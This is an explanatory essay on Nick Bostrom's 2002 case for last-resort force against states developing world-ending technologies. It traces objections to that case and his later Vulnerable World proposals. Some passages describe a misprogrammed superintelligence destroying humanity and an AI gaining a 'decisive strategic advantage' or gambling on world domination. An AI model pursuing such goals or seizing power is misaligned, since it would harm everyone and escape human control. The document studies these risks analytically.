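# Last-resort preemptive action against states developing dangerous technologies

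## What does striking first mean, and which technologies are at issue?

Last-resort preemptive action is the use of force by a powerful state or coalition to stop another country from developing a technology that could destroy humanity, after persuasion has failed. Treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so if one country outside a treaty can build something that endangers everyone, the signatories can all comply and be no safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, illustrated this problem with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. If most governments pass and enforce laws against a destructive form of it, but a few less scrupulous governments keep developing it, the laws do little to reduce the danger. Paying the holdouts to join may not work either, since a country that knows how badly the others need its signature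 can keep raising the price, even when it would be better off inside the treaty. Bostrom concluded that a state or coalition must be ready to act without general consent and, in the extreme case, to attack.

### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom arrived at the category by sorting dangers according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover; an existential disaster affects everyone and allows no recovery. A world war fought with conventional weapons doesn't qualify, nor does a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually rebuild after either. Bostrom also excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though it would be terrible for the cities attacked. A permanent halt to technological development would count, even if people went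 on living.

Bostrom uses "risk" to mean the best estimate people can make at the time. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later knowledge ruled this out, but he still classes the first detonation as an existential risk because there was some reason for doubt in 1945. A government could therefore attack in good faith to avert an existential risk and learn afterwards that there had never been any danger.

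### Preemptive and preventive attack

Writers on the ethics of war classify first strikes by how imminent the enemy's attack is. The philosopher Randall Dipert gives the usual definitions in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006). A preemptive war is one started in the reasonable belief that an enemy attack is imminent. A preventive war is one started against a country that has not attacked, in the reasonable belief that it will do so at some later or indefinite time. "Anticipatory" covers both.

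The standard example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egypt on June 5, 1967, which opened the Six Day War. In the preceding three weeks, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and announced that if war came, it would aim to destroy Israel. The political philosopher Michael Walzer defends the strike as legitimate in *Just and Unjust Wars*, although he thinks it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the war itself. He therefore requires a "sufficient threat" rather than an imminent attack.

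A recent case of prevention is Israel's assault on Iran in June 2025, which Israel justified as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. Israeli leaders called it preemptive. According to the political scientist Stacie Goddard, cited in The Noon Post, they routinely use this word for strikes that look more like preventive war.

Bostrom uses "preemptive" in the same loose way. He recommends "preemptive action" against a country that has decided to develop a hazardous technology without adequate controls but has made no preparations to attack anyone. In the usual legal sense an attack on that country would be preventive, and much of the law of self-defence depends on the difference between preemption and prevention. His case doesn't quite fit Dipert's definition of prevention either, because that definition assumes that the target will attack one day. A definition from the Royal Australian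 Air Force fits better, since it says that a preventive strike keeps an adversary from acquiring the capability to attack. But "adversary" is still too strong, because the government might want the technology for its factories and have no quarrel with its neighbours. Bostrom fears that the technology will spread from laboratory to laboratory until it reaches somebody who wants to use it for killing.

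### Assemblers and replicators

The hazardous technology in Bostrom's example is the assembler, a hypothetical machine that could build a wide range of objects with atomic precision. An operator would supply a detailed design, some simple chemicals and energy, and the machine would build the object. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, reproduces his picture of the device: a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, a tape that carries the instructions, and conveyors that bring in molecules. The arm presses each atom or small group of atoms into position, where it bonds to the unfinished structure. Drexler expected assemblers to work fast, and compared them to enzymes that process almost a million molecules a second. The survey also quotes his statement that assemblers would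 be unable to build some possible structures. Most of what is now called nanotechnology is different. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy notes that the term also covers carbon nanotubes and folded DNA, which do not provide a programmable way to manufacture large objects.

A replicator is a hypothetical microscopic machine that copies itself. The dangerous kind would do so by consuming living matter. Bostrom describes bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt or organic material and destroy the biosphere by eating it, poisoning it, burning it or blocking out the sun. The danger comes from doubling. If a machine and all its copies each copied themselves once an hour, one machine would become nearly 17 million in a day. Drexler warned in 1986 that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", as quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating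 Machines*. This scenario is popularly called "gray goo".

Assemblers and replicators are easily confused, and the difference affects how strong the case for force could be. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler later argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing would not need self-copying machines and could be inherently safe, although runaway replicators remained possible under the laws of physics. His argument weakens the fear of an accident but does much less to answer Bostrom's fear, which was mainly of malice. Bostrom accepted that careful engineers could prevent accidents, for instance by making their machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. But someone who wanted to destroy the biosphere would leave out such precautions, and Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to design than a worldwide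 defence against it.

More than twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler. The nearest thing to a progress report is *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. The team used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, at four degrees above absolute zero. They placed tall molecules upright on a silicon surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms at its tip, and brought a flat silicon chip towards one of them until the carbon bonded to the chip. When they drew the chip away, the pair broke off the molecule and stayed on the chip. They repeated this with fresh molecules, and the largest pattern they made was an X of 18 carbon atoms.

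A single placement on a prepared site succeeded 93 per cent of the time. At that rate, without error correction, a run of 100 placements would come out right about once in 1,400 attempts. A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports a redesigned molecule that removed single silicon atoms from the chip in all 163 trials. The team used it to make structures by removing about ten atoms in sequence. So reliability can improve quickly for one operation. Still, the builder in both papers is a laboratory microscope run by specialists, and nothing in either comes close to copying itself.

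### Superintelligence, compute and data centres

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom listed it in the same 2002 paper, under the heading "badly programmed superintelligence". He worried that its makers would give it the wrong goal by mistake. For example, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom roughly ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out, and called the ranking tentative. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first.

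The order of urgency has since changed, if only because an industry is now developing one of the two technologies. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, but companies are training systems that some people expect to lead to one. These are frontier models, which the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, defines as the most capable AI models available at a given time. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it and gradually adjusting the numbers inside it, called "weights", until it predicts patterns well. Training requires a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once.

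The chips sit in AI data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of these centres, defines one as one or more neighbouring buildings that run specialised AI hardware under a common owner or operator. The largest in the database as of November 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and the power capacity for its hardware at 1,246 megawatts. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Most of the largest sites are American. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia, China, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about an eighteenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

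Installations of this size are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the features an analyst can identify in commercial images: very large halls with flat, pale roofs, clusters of cooling fans, rows of backup generators, and electrical substations. Frontier AI currently needs large, easily identifiable plants, unlike the nanotechnology in Bostrom's example. One reason he feared nanotechnology was that it would need neither such plants nor rare isotopes, so inspectors would have little to look for.

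Satellite images are of limited use to a state that wants to stop a rival, because they cannot show which chips a building contains, how many there are or what they are doing. Smaller data centres can occupy ordinary city buildings and show none of the usual signs. The 86 sites in the database held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so more than half was elsewhere. One data centre can also train a new model while serving customers of an old one, so an attack meant to stop the training would very likely stop the service too.

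### The range of coercion

A government can put pressure on another in many ways short of invasion. Diplomats can offer money, technology or security guarantees in return for signing an agreement, and threaten isolation if the other government refuses. Sanctions cut a country's trade or freeze its assets until it complies. Export controls are narrower because they withhold the particular goods a programme needs, which for AI are chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

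Sabotage, the next method, is covert damage, done with explosives or malicious software, that the responsible government can deny. Airstrikes destroy a facility openly and leave the government that built it in power. An invasion sends in soldiers who can search buildings, seize equipment and, if necessary, replace the government. Real campaigns mix these methods. The Israeli assault of June 2025, for example, combined an attack on Iran's nuclear infrastructure with assassinations.

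Measures differ in how they work as well as in severity. Sanctions, when they succeed, change a government's mind. Export controls and airstrikes can delay a programme even if its leaders remain determined, but they leave the knowledge intact. Bombing a data centre destroys its chips, but a copy of the model's weights on a computer in another city survives, and so do the engineers, unless the attacker has set out to kill them too. Threats, like sanctions, work by changing a government's mind, and Bostrom's proposal allows "force or the threat of force" to make a country sign after persuasion has failed.

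Last-resort force is force used only after persuasion, incentives and pressure have failed. No rule fixes how long a government must keep trying them. Walzer prefers measures short of war whenever they promise similar or nearly similar results, but he declines to say in advance how long they must run, because that depends on the case. In 1967, Israel could not wait long because its army relied on reservists and could not keep them in uniform for long. In Bostrom's example, most of the research behind the first assembler is already public and other laboratories are a few steps behind, so sanctions that need ten years to work would be of no use.

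## What did Bostrom recommend in 2002, and did he keep to it?

Bostrom made his recommendation in section 9.3 of *Existential Risks*, titled "Retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". The section is seven paragraphs long and comes near the end of a paper that mostly catalogues ways humanity might perish. He tells a story about nanotechnology that contains an argument with eight premises. Three are suppositions, labelled as such below. He argues for the other five or simply asserts them.

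1. Agreement among all the world's states takes a long time to reach and is often impossible.
2. A leading laboratory has just built an assembler (supposition).
3. Dangerous replicators are much easier to build than a defence that would stop them (supposition).
4. Most of the research behind the assembler is public, so other laboratories will soon build their own (supposition).
5. The technology will therefore reach people who want to cause destruction, and sooner or later one of them will release a replicator that destroys the biosphere.
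6. The only way to prevent this is to control assemblers everywhere until a reliable defence is in place.
7. Some states may refuse these controls, even under pressure.
8. Where inaction would very probably lead to an existential catastrophe, the need to prevent it overrides the usual prohibition on violating a state's sovereignty.

Bostrom concluded in 2002 that once every attempt at persuasion has failed, a powerful state or coalition must use or threaten force to make holdout states accept controls on dangerous technologies.

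Bostrom's assembler is hypothetical, so its nonexistence doesn't refute his argument, but his conclusion applies to no actual country until somebody shows that the conditions hold. Elsewhere in the paper he gives some reasons to think that they might. To illustrate how dangerous knowledge spreads, he cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work in the open literature. Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain such results, in biology or in nanotechnology, however dangerous they were. He gives less support for the claim that attack is easier than defence, writing only that it "seems" easier, without explaining why.

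The inference from the spread of the technology to near-certain disaster depends on how many people get access. If *n* people could each destroy the world, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one person in a million would do it, the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent when a thousand people are able to, and over 99 per cent when five million are. With ten governments, each having a one per cent chance of misusing the technology, it is slightly under 10 per cent. So Bostrom's confidence depends mainly on the "lone psychopaths" at the end of his story, although the attack would fall on governments. He has to assume that a government with assemblers would fail to keep them out of private hands. Governments seem to have kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, but those weapons, unlike assemblers as he imagined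 them, require scarce materials and large plants.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the attack would work and would not cause a disaster of its own. If the holdout has a large nuclear arsenal, an attack could start an all-out nuclear war, which he ranks second among sudden extinctions.

### Development as "an act of aggression"

Bostrom justifies the attack in two ways. He appeals to necessity, arguing that the survival of humankind matters more than the sovereignty of one state. He also blames the target. Even if it has used no violence, he writes, its "mere decision" to develop the technology without sufficient regulation must count as "an act of aggression", because it exposes the rest of the world to more risk than "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions" would.

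The comparison is more reasonable than it may sound. Most of the earth is ocean or thinly populated land, so a few missiles fired at random would probably miss every city. A one per cent chance of killing all of the roughly six billion people alive in 2002 amounts to 60 million expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born. The comparison also lets Bostrom claim that aggression doesn't require hostility towards anyone, because most people would call a government that fired missiles at random an aggressor even if it had no particular victim in mind.

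Still, the size of a risk doesn't determine whether imposing it is aggression. Missiles that a government has launched can kill people without anyone else doing wrong. In Bostrom's story, a government decides to build a manufacturing machine, and catastrophe follows only if the technology leaks and someone else turns it into a weapon. Building the machine looks more like gross negligence than aggression. Lawyers ordinarily reserve "aggression" for the use of armed force, so Bostrom is using the word much more broadly than they do.

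His standard also covers one country too many. The first assembler comes from a "leading lab", and the state where that lab is located is the most likely leader of the coalition. But unless that state had sufficient regulation in place beforehand, its own decision to go ahead was an act of aggression by the same test.

Bostrom's choice between the two justifications affects what the attacker owes afterwards. An aggressor has little ground to complain when others resist it, but someone who acts from necessity may harm people who have done nothing wrong. Bostrom seems to accept this, because he suggests that compensation may be appropriate for the people of the "offending country", many of whom bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' decisions.

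### The limits he set

Compensation is one of several restrictions. Force may be used only after pressure has failed, and only where a failure to act would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability". Bostrom gives no number for this probability. The controls could let a state keep its assemblers if it accepted thorough monitoring and temporary limits on their use. The attack must be decisive enough to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and no greater than that requires.

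The limit on force is weaker than it looks, because it permits whatever force is needed to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. That would take a great deal in this scenario, where a single replicator could destroy the biosphere. Airstrikes would leave the knowledge intact and might miss hidden laboratories. To be reasonably sure of success, the coalition would have to search the country and keep monitoring it, which would require either an occupation or a government willing to let inspectors in everywhere.

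Bostrom also wanted the moral case for preemption to be widely recognized in advance. He thought democracies would find it difficult to act decisively without some public support, which would be hard to get before people had seen what was at stake. He argued that governments couldn't wait for a small disaster to persuade voters, as they can with most dangers, because the first disaster might be one humanity couldn't recover from. In a footnote, he conceded that advocating a position can have consequences of its own that complicate the planning, but he didn't say what they are. An obvious one is that a country expecting an attack has good reason to hide its laboratories or work faster.

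### Maxipok and the rest of the paper

In the sections around this one, Bostrom emphasizes cooperation much more. Section 9.2 calls for an international framework to share the costs of reducing existential risk. He describes this reduction as a global public good, which benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it. Each state is therefore tempted to leave the expense to others. He proposes force for cases in which such a framework fails.

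Section 9.4, on the limits of bans, is harder to reconcile with the case for force. Bostrom writes that preventing the development of a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible. An imperfect ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough, since a little cheating does only a little harm, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. So a coalition that had forced every holdout to sign would still have to police all the world's laboratories, including its own, with almost no margin for error.

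He proposes to deal with this by buying time through "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the defence arrives before too many people can attack. He even includes superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. It has dangers of its own, but he thought humanity would have to face them at some point anyway. On this view, the controls only have to last until the defence works, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how long that would take.

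The paper ends with a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Extinction is the worst possible result of every action, because no action can reduce its risk to zero, so maximin implies that people should simply enjoy themselves while they can.

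Bostrom doesn't invoke maxipok in his section on force, but it is easy to apply there. Suppose that leaving a holdout alone carries a 10 per cent chance of existential disaster, and that an attack would remove this danger but carry a 5 per cent chance of a different one, such as a nuclear war from which civilisation never recovers. Under maxipok, the attack is the better choice because it gives a 95 per cent chance of avoiding existential disaster, compared with 90 per cent for restraint. If the chance of such a war were 15 per cent, restraint would be better.

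This calculation leaves out the people the attack would kill. Since a conventional world war is not an existential disaster, even one that killed tens of millions would be an "okay" outcome. Bostrom guards against this reading by calling the rule a "prima facie suggestion" and noting that there are moral objectives besides preventing global disaster. His limits on force partly express those other objectives, since maxipok itself would not require an attacker to pay compensation or spare anyone.

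Maxipok doesn't always favour force, however. Bostrom's catalogue of existential disasters includes a lasting, repressive world government, and a coalition able to inspect every laboratory on earth would have some of the powers such a government needs. Anyone applying the rule would have to count that danger among the risks of attacking.

Bostrom's view of national power is also mixed. In section 9.4 he welcomes some military advances when "countries we identify as responsible" make them, because these advances increase "our" superiority over potential enemies. In the next section he advises governments to shift gradually from seeking security "through unilateral strength" to building an international system that can prevent arms races. He leaves open which policies would achieve this.

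### Gubrud's objection

Bostrom's description of that goal, "an integrated international security system", matches a phrase in a paper he cites. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (2000), Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote that the world would ultimately need such a system if assemblers were feasible. Bostrom thanks Gubrud for comments. They agreed that assemblers would call for worldwide control, but Gubrud feared a different disaster and took a much darker view of threats.

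Gubrud feared a war between states that both have assemblers. A self-copying factory might double itself in as little as fifteen minutes, so a country that started an hour before its rival would have sixteen times as many factories, until one of them ran short of materials. No government could risk letting a rival begin first, a problem strategists call arms-race instability. Crisis instability is the corresponding pressure to attack first. At sea and in orbit, the two sides' miniature weapons would mingle close together, and an attacker could strike everywhere at once before the victim could pass on a warning. Gubrud expected fully automated production run by advanced AI to create much the same instability, even without assemblers.

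Gubrud cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a warning. President Kennedy's top military advisers urged him to attack Cuba immediately, without knowing what an attack would set off. Gubrud writes that the Soviet commander there had standing orders to respond with tactical nuclear weapons, which both sides would probably have taken as the start of a general nuclear war.

Early in his catalogue of risks, Bostrom cites Gubrud for both kinds of instability. He should have returned to them when he recommended force, because a well-known readiness to attack gives a suspicious state another reason to arm quickly.

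Gubrud argued that threats would also damage the cooperation that arms control depends on. States can confirm that nobody is building up a huge arsenal only if they let one another monitor their territory, and a state under threat is likely to withdraw from a weak agreement in a serious crisis. He therefore wanted governments to set up the controls while relations were calm. They would then develop a single global security regime by mutual agreement, while keeping the right to make their own local laws. He warned that governments would be on course for the next world war if they failed to consider alternatives to unilateral "peace through strength".

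Gubrud also doubted that any state would be strong enough to do what Bostrom recommended. A country that won the race to assemblers would have at most a few years to impose a world order before others caught up, and probably not even that. Nuclear weapons would continue to deter it for a long time, and he thought the leaders of a democracy would recoil from an unprovoked war against a large country, even one that had lost its nuclear weapons. Bostrom had noticed the same reluctance, which is why he wanted to prepare public opinion, but Gubrud thought planners should expect it to last in democracies.

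Gubrud's objection is strongest when the holdout is a great power. It is weaker when the holdout is a small country with no nuclear weapons or powerful allies, because a coalition that attacked it would not be starting a contest between equals. Gubrud also has no real answer to a government that refuses every agreement, which is the case Bostrom was writing about. He worries little about a lone killer. He dismisses the idea of a self-copying genocidal germ partly because it would endanger its creators and be useless against an enemy whose war machines run without people, but neither reason would stop someone who wanted everyone dead.

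### *Superintelligence* and the first nuclear monopoly

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether one AI project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority for complete world domination. To judge how large a lead is plausible, he looked at six technologies over which the superpowers had competed in the twentieth century. The runner-up had been between one month and five years behind. In the 2002 story, the coalition has only this kind of lead time to persuade, threaten and attack the holdouts before they build their own assemblers. Five years might be enough for serious diplomacy, but a month would leave time for little more than an ultimatum.

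The nearest historical parallel is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. According to the archived Wikipedia article *Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom notes that the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell advocated a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, or the threat of one, to keep it from getting the bomb. He mentions them as evidence against the common assumption that a highly intelligent being would not be aggressive.

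Von Neumann's position uncomfortably resembles Bostrom's 2002 argument. Bostrom reports in a footnote that von Neumann is said to have been "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Anyone who believes this can easily defend a preventive strike. But the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, and the war von Neumann expected has not come. This doesn't prove that the danger was small, since the world may have been lucky, but it does show that a brilliant and well-informed person can be certain of a catastrophe that doesn't happen.

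Readers in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of the chapter, disagreed about whether an American attack on the Soviet Union would have succeeded. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the few bombs it had. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third recalled Bostrom's point that governments are risk-averse, and so would probably decline an even chance of global supremacy or destruction, while an AI with different values might accept. These comments carry little authority. But if the third reader has Bostrom right, Bostrom had by then identified a reason why governments would seldom follow his 2002 advice, at least against an opponent able to retaliate.

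### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom generalised the problem. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks the reader to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and many cities would have been destroyed.

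Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what is forbidden, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

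He describes four kinds of vulnerability. A Type-1 technology makes mass destruction so easy that a handful of malicious people would bring it about, as with the battery-powered bomb. A Type-2a technology gives powerful states a reason to use their destructive power, for instance by letting whichever side fires its nuclear missiles first escape retaliation. In Type-2b, many people each do a little damage for their own benefit, and the total is ruinous, as in his imagined case of a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people who have taken ordinary care set it off by accident.

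These categories separate two fears that the 2002 paper had not clearly distinguished. A psychopath with a replicator belongs to Type-1, and Gubrud's arms race belongs to Type-2a. The two fears call for different remedies, and a remedy for one can aggravate the other. If a coalition regularly attacks countries that might leak a dangerous technology, it gives every other country a reason to arm early and to strike first in a crisis.

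For Type-1 dangers, Bostrom turns to what he calls preventive policing, the ability to intercept almost anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. His extreme example is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, software analyses the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name, "freedom tag", to remind readers how a government could abuse it. For dangers from states, he proposes global governance strong enough to settle the gravest disputes, even when countries have powerful reasons to break an agreement or never to sign it.

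In his 2019 paper, Bostrom treats the holdout state more mildly. He imagines a world where one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, and a country that refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. He calls such a country a "delinquent member of the international community", compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and says other states would have "ground for complaint". In 2002 he had said that a country in a similar position was committing aggression and that the others had a responsibility to use force if nothing else worked. In the 2019 paper he does not call for attacking the holdout or discuss how much force would be proportionate. He does say that an effective global institution "could compel every state to do its part", but he does not describe what would happen to a state that resisted.

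Bostrom also changed the scale of disaster that concerned him. His earlier recommendation applied only where humanity's whole future was in danger. In the later paper he sets the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the 2019 population is more than a billion people, but humanity could recover from such a loss. He therefore proposes less violent measures than before, but for a wider range of disasters.

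Much of the original reasoning survives. Bostrom still recommends differential technological development, although he now says that it cannot by itself protect a world in which attackers permanently keep the advantage. He still opposes a permanent halt to technology, which he again classed as an existential catastrophe in a 2013 paper. He still thinks that governments must prepare before the danger is visible. One reluctant country can delay an agreement for decades, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind. A surveillance system takes years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours before the system is needed. The preparation he had in mind in 2002 was building public support for a possible war, but by 2019 it was creating permanent institutions.

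Bostrom acknowledges that those institutions would themselves be dangerous. They could protect a despot from rebellion, and a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. He claims only that the possibility of a black ball counts in favour of stronger policing and governance, and that other considerations might count for more.

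He did not give up on unilateral action either. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory "theoretically" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a scheme on the rest of the world in a dire emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. He adds in a note that unilateral imposition may be faster than negotiation, but that it requires an actor who can overpower everyone else, and a world with such an actor already has a weak or latent form of global governance. A state that dominant would seldom have to attack anyone, because the threat would be enough. Bostrom doesn't explain how a state could become that dominant without setting off the arms race that Gubrud warned about.

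## Was the recommendation a response to the Iraq war?

Bostrom published his recommendation a year before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and he had defended a more aggressive version of the idea in 1997, so he wasn't responding to the war. It is easy to think he was, because he writes about "rogue nations", coalitions and preemptive strikes, vocabulary that President George W. Bush made famous soon afterwards. It is less certain whether Bostrom reworded the recommendation after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when American officials were already discussing a war with Iraq.

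### The date of the text

Bostrom presented an early version of the paper in April 2001 in Palo Alto, California, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. On May 12, he told a mailing list that he now had a "presentable version" on his website and would give the paper again in Berlin. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, an undated notice on the Foresight Institute's site, he called the paper a "beefed-up version" of the talk and asked for suggestions, so he expected to keep changing it.

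Neither announcement mentions force. The abstract he posted in May refers to "several implications for policy and ethics", and according to the Foresight notice, the paper pays particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. Both descriptions would fit a paper with or without section 9.3, the section on force, so it remains unclear whether the May 2001 text already included it.

Bostrom writes in a footnote to the published paper, "This was written before the 9-11 tragedy." The footnote dates only the passage it is attached to, a recommendation in section 9.5 to spend more of the world's defence budgets on things like disease monitoring, civil defence and stockpiles of drugs. It also shows that he went back over the paper after the attacks, when he could have changed the section on force as well. He adds in the same note that American defence priorities had since moved in the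 direction he advocated, but he is referring to those budgets, not praising preemption.

Bostrom's paper was circulating before a journal published it. On February 25, 2002, Atkins (2002), in *Re: Top 10 ways the world will end*, recommended it to another mailing-list member as one of the "more definitive works" on the subject and sent him to Bostrom's website. Oxford University's record dates its publication to March 1, 2002.

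Bush had called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil" on January 29 and said he would not wait while dangers gathered. He set out his doctrine of preemption in a speech at West Point on June 1, and the White House published it in the National Security Strategy that September. If Bostrom wrote section 9.3 at the last possible moment, he could have had the talk of war in mind, but not the doctrine or the invasion, which came later. His messages from 1997 make it unlikely that even the talk of war inspired the recommendation.

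### The 1997 debate

The Extropians mailing list was an email forum for people who hoped technology would free humans from ageing and other biological limits. In August 1997 its members were arguing about how to prevent a "gray goo" disaster. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, thought the first country to master nanotechnology would probably gain "world dominion". Another member, Mark Grant, parodied this by imagining the same prediction made in 1937 about the first nuclear power and in 1337 about the first gunpowder power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, quoted the parody in full in *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (Yudkowsky, 1997).

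In *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) expected that even if progress toward self-copying machines was long and slow, at some point a slight technical advance would bring an enormous military advantage. The country that made that advance first would easily defeat a rival one generation behind. His opponent complained that he had changed the subject from a fanatic with gray goo to a war between nations. Bostrom replied that the fanatic becomes dangerous only once everybody can get nanotechnology, and that before then one has to ask what the big, leading institutions would do. Section 9.3 keeps this sequence, since the coalition has to act before the technology spreads.

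Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, worried about what those institutions would do. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (1997), he thought that most people would not destroy the world if they had the power, but that the world would be destroyed if everyone had it. He asked whether the first groups to have it would attack everybody else to make their advantage permanent. Two days later, he pointed out that countries must often have held an overwhelming but temporary military lead, yet most ethical systems condemn using such a lead to destroy a potential competitor. He argued that if ethics distils long experience of what actions lead to, then there is probably something wrong with the reasoning in favour of striking first.

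Finney's example was the American nuclear monopoly after the Second World War. He admitted that leaving the Soviet Union alone had bad consequences, including the Cold War and decades of Soviet mistreatment of its own people. But he thought that if America had destroyed the Soviet Union, it would have become a "heavy-handed, feared tyrant". After using nuclear weapons on Japan and then Russia, it might have used them on China, Vietnam or Cuba, and might have had to suppress protests at home. He expected a conqueror armed with nanotechnology to become the same kind of tyrant, but worse.

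Answering on September 5 in *Re: Goo prophylaxis:consensus*, Bostrom (1997) refused to treat traditional morality as strong evidence, partly because it developed in circumstances very different from those of the first nanotechnological power, and partly because he found many of its rules bizarre, such as the bans on pork and condoms. Grant (1997), in the same thread, replied that the old dietary laws had probably prevented outbreaks of disease. This helps Finney less than it seems to, because a rule that was sensible in one setting can be useless in another. Finney could have made a stronger argument that the temptation to destroy a rival during a temporary lead has come up many times, so past experience is at least relevant to this kind of situation.

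Bostrom cited von Neumann's and Russell's support for a strike on the Soviet Union, as he would again in *Superintelligence*, but said that he didn't know what would have been best, even with hindsight. He found it interesting that the strike never happened, and feared that the next country with such a lead might hold back too, "even if that will predictably cause the end of the world".

He then proposed that everyone willing to cooperate could join the dominant power in a coalition. He hoped that this would include most of the world, "perhaps excluding some rogue states and possibly China". The coalition would force the excluded countries to cooperate or give up their military power. Bostrom said that this would mean dissolving their armed forces, but not exterminating their populations, and doing "whatever it takes" to keep them from ever obtaining a level of nanotechnology that was dangerous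 relative to everyone else's defences.

The 2002 recommendation is milder. Bostrom no longer names China, and the coalition has to make the holdouts accept controls rather than disarm them completely. So he had already moderated the proposal before the Iraq war damaged preemption's reputation.

Bostrom mentions Saddam Hussein in the 1997 message, but only in an argument he attributes to an imaginary "somebody". This person might say that the United States had become virtuous since the Soviet collapse, restraining tyrants like Saddam, and could have started doing so 40 years earlier if it had defeated the Soviet Union at once. Bostrom responds, "Who knows?" He is discussing a war that might have happened in the 1940s, not giving a view about invading Iraq.

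Bostrom had claimed that, ethics aside, a nanotechnological power able to eliminate its competitors would gain more than it lost by doing so. The objection most relevant to later events came from another member, McCluskey (1997), who replied in the same thread that this holds only if the attacker can reliably predict the outcome. A failed first strike would leave a powerful enemy with a much stronger motive to destroy the attacker.

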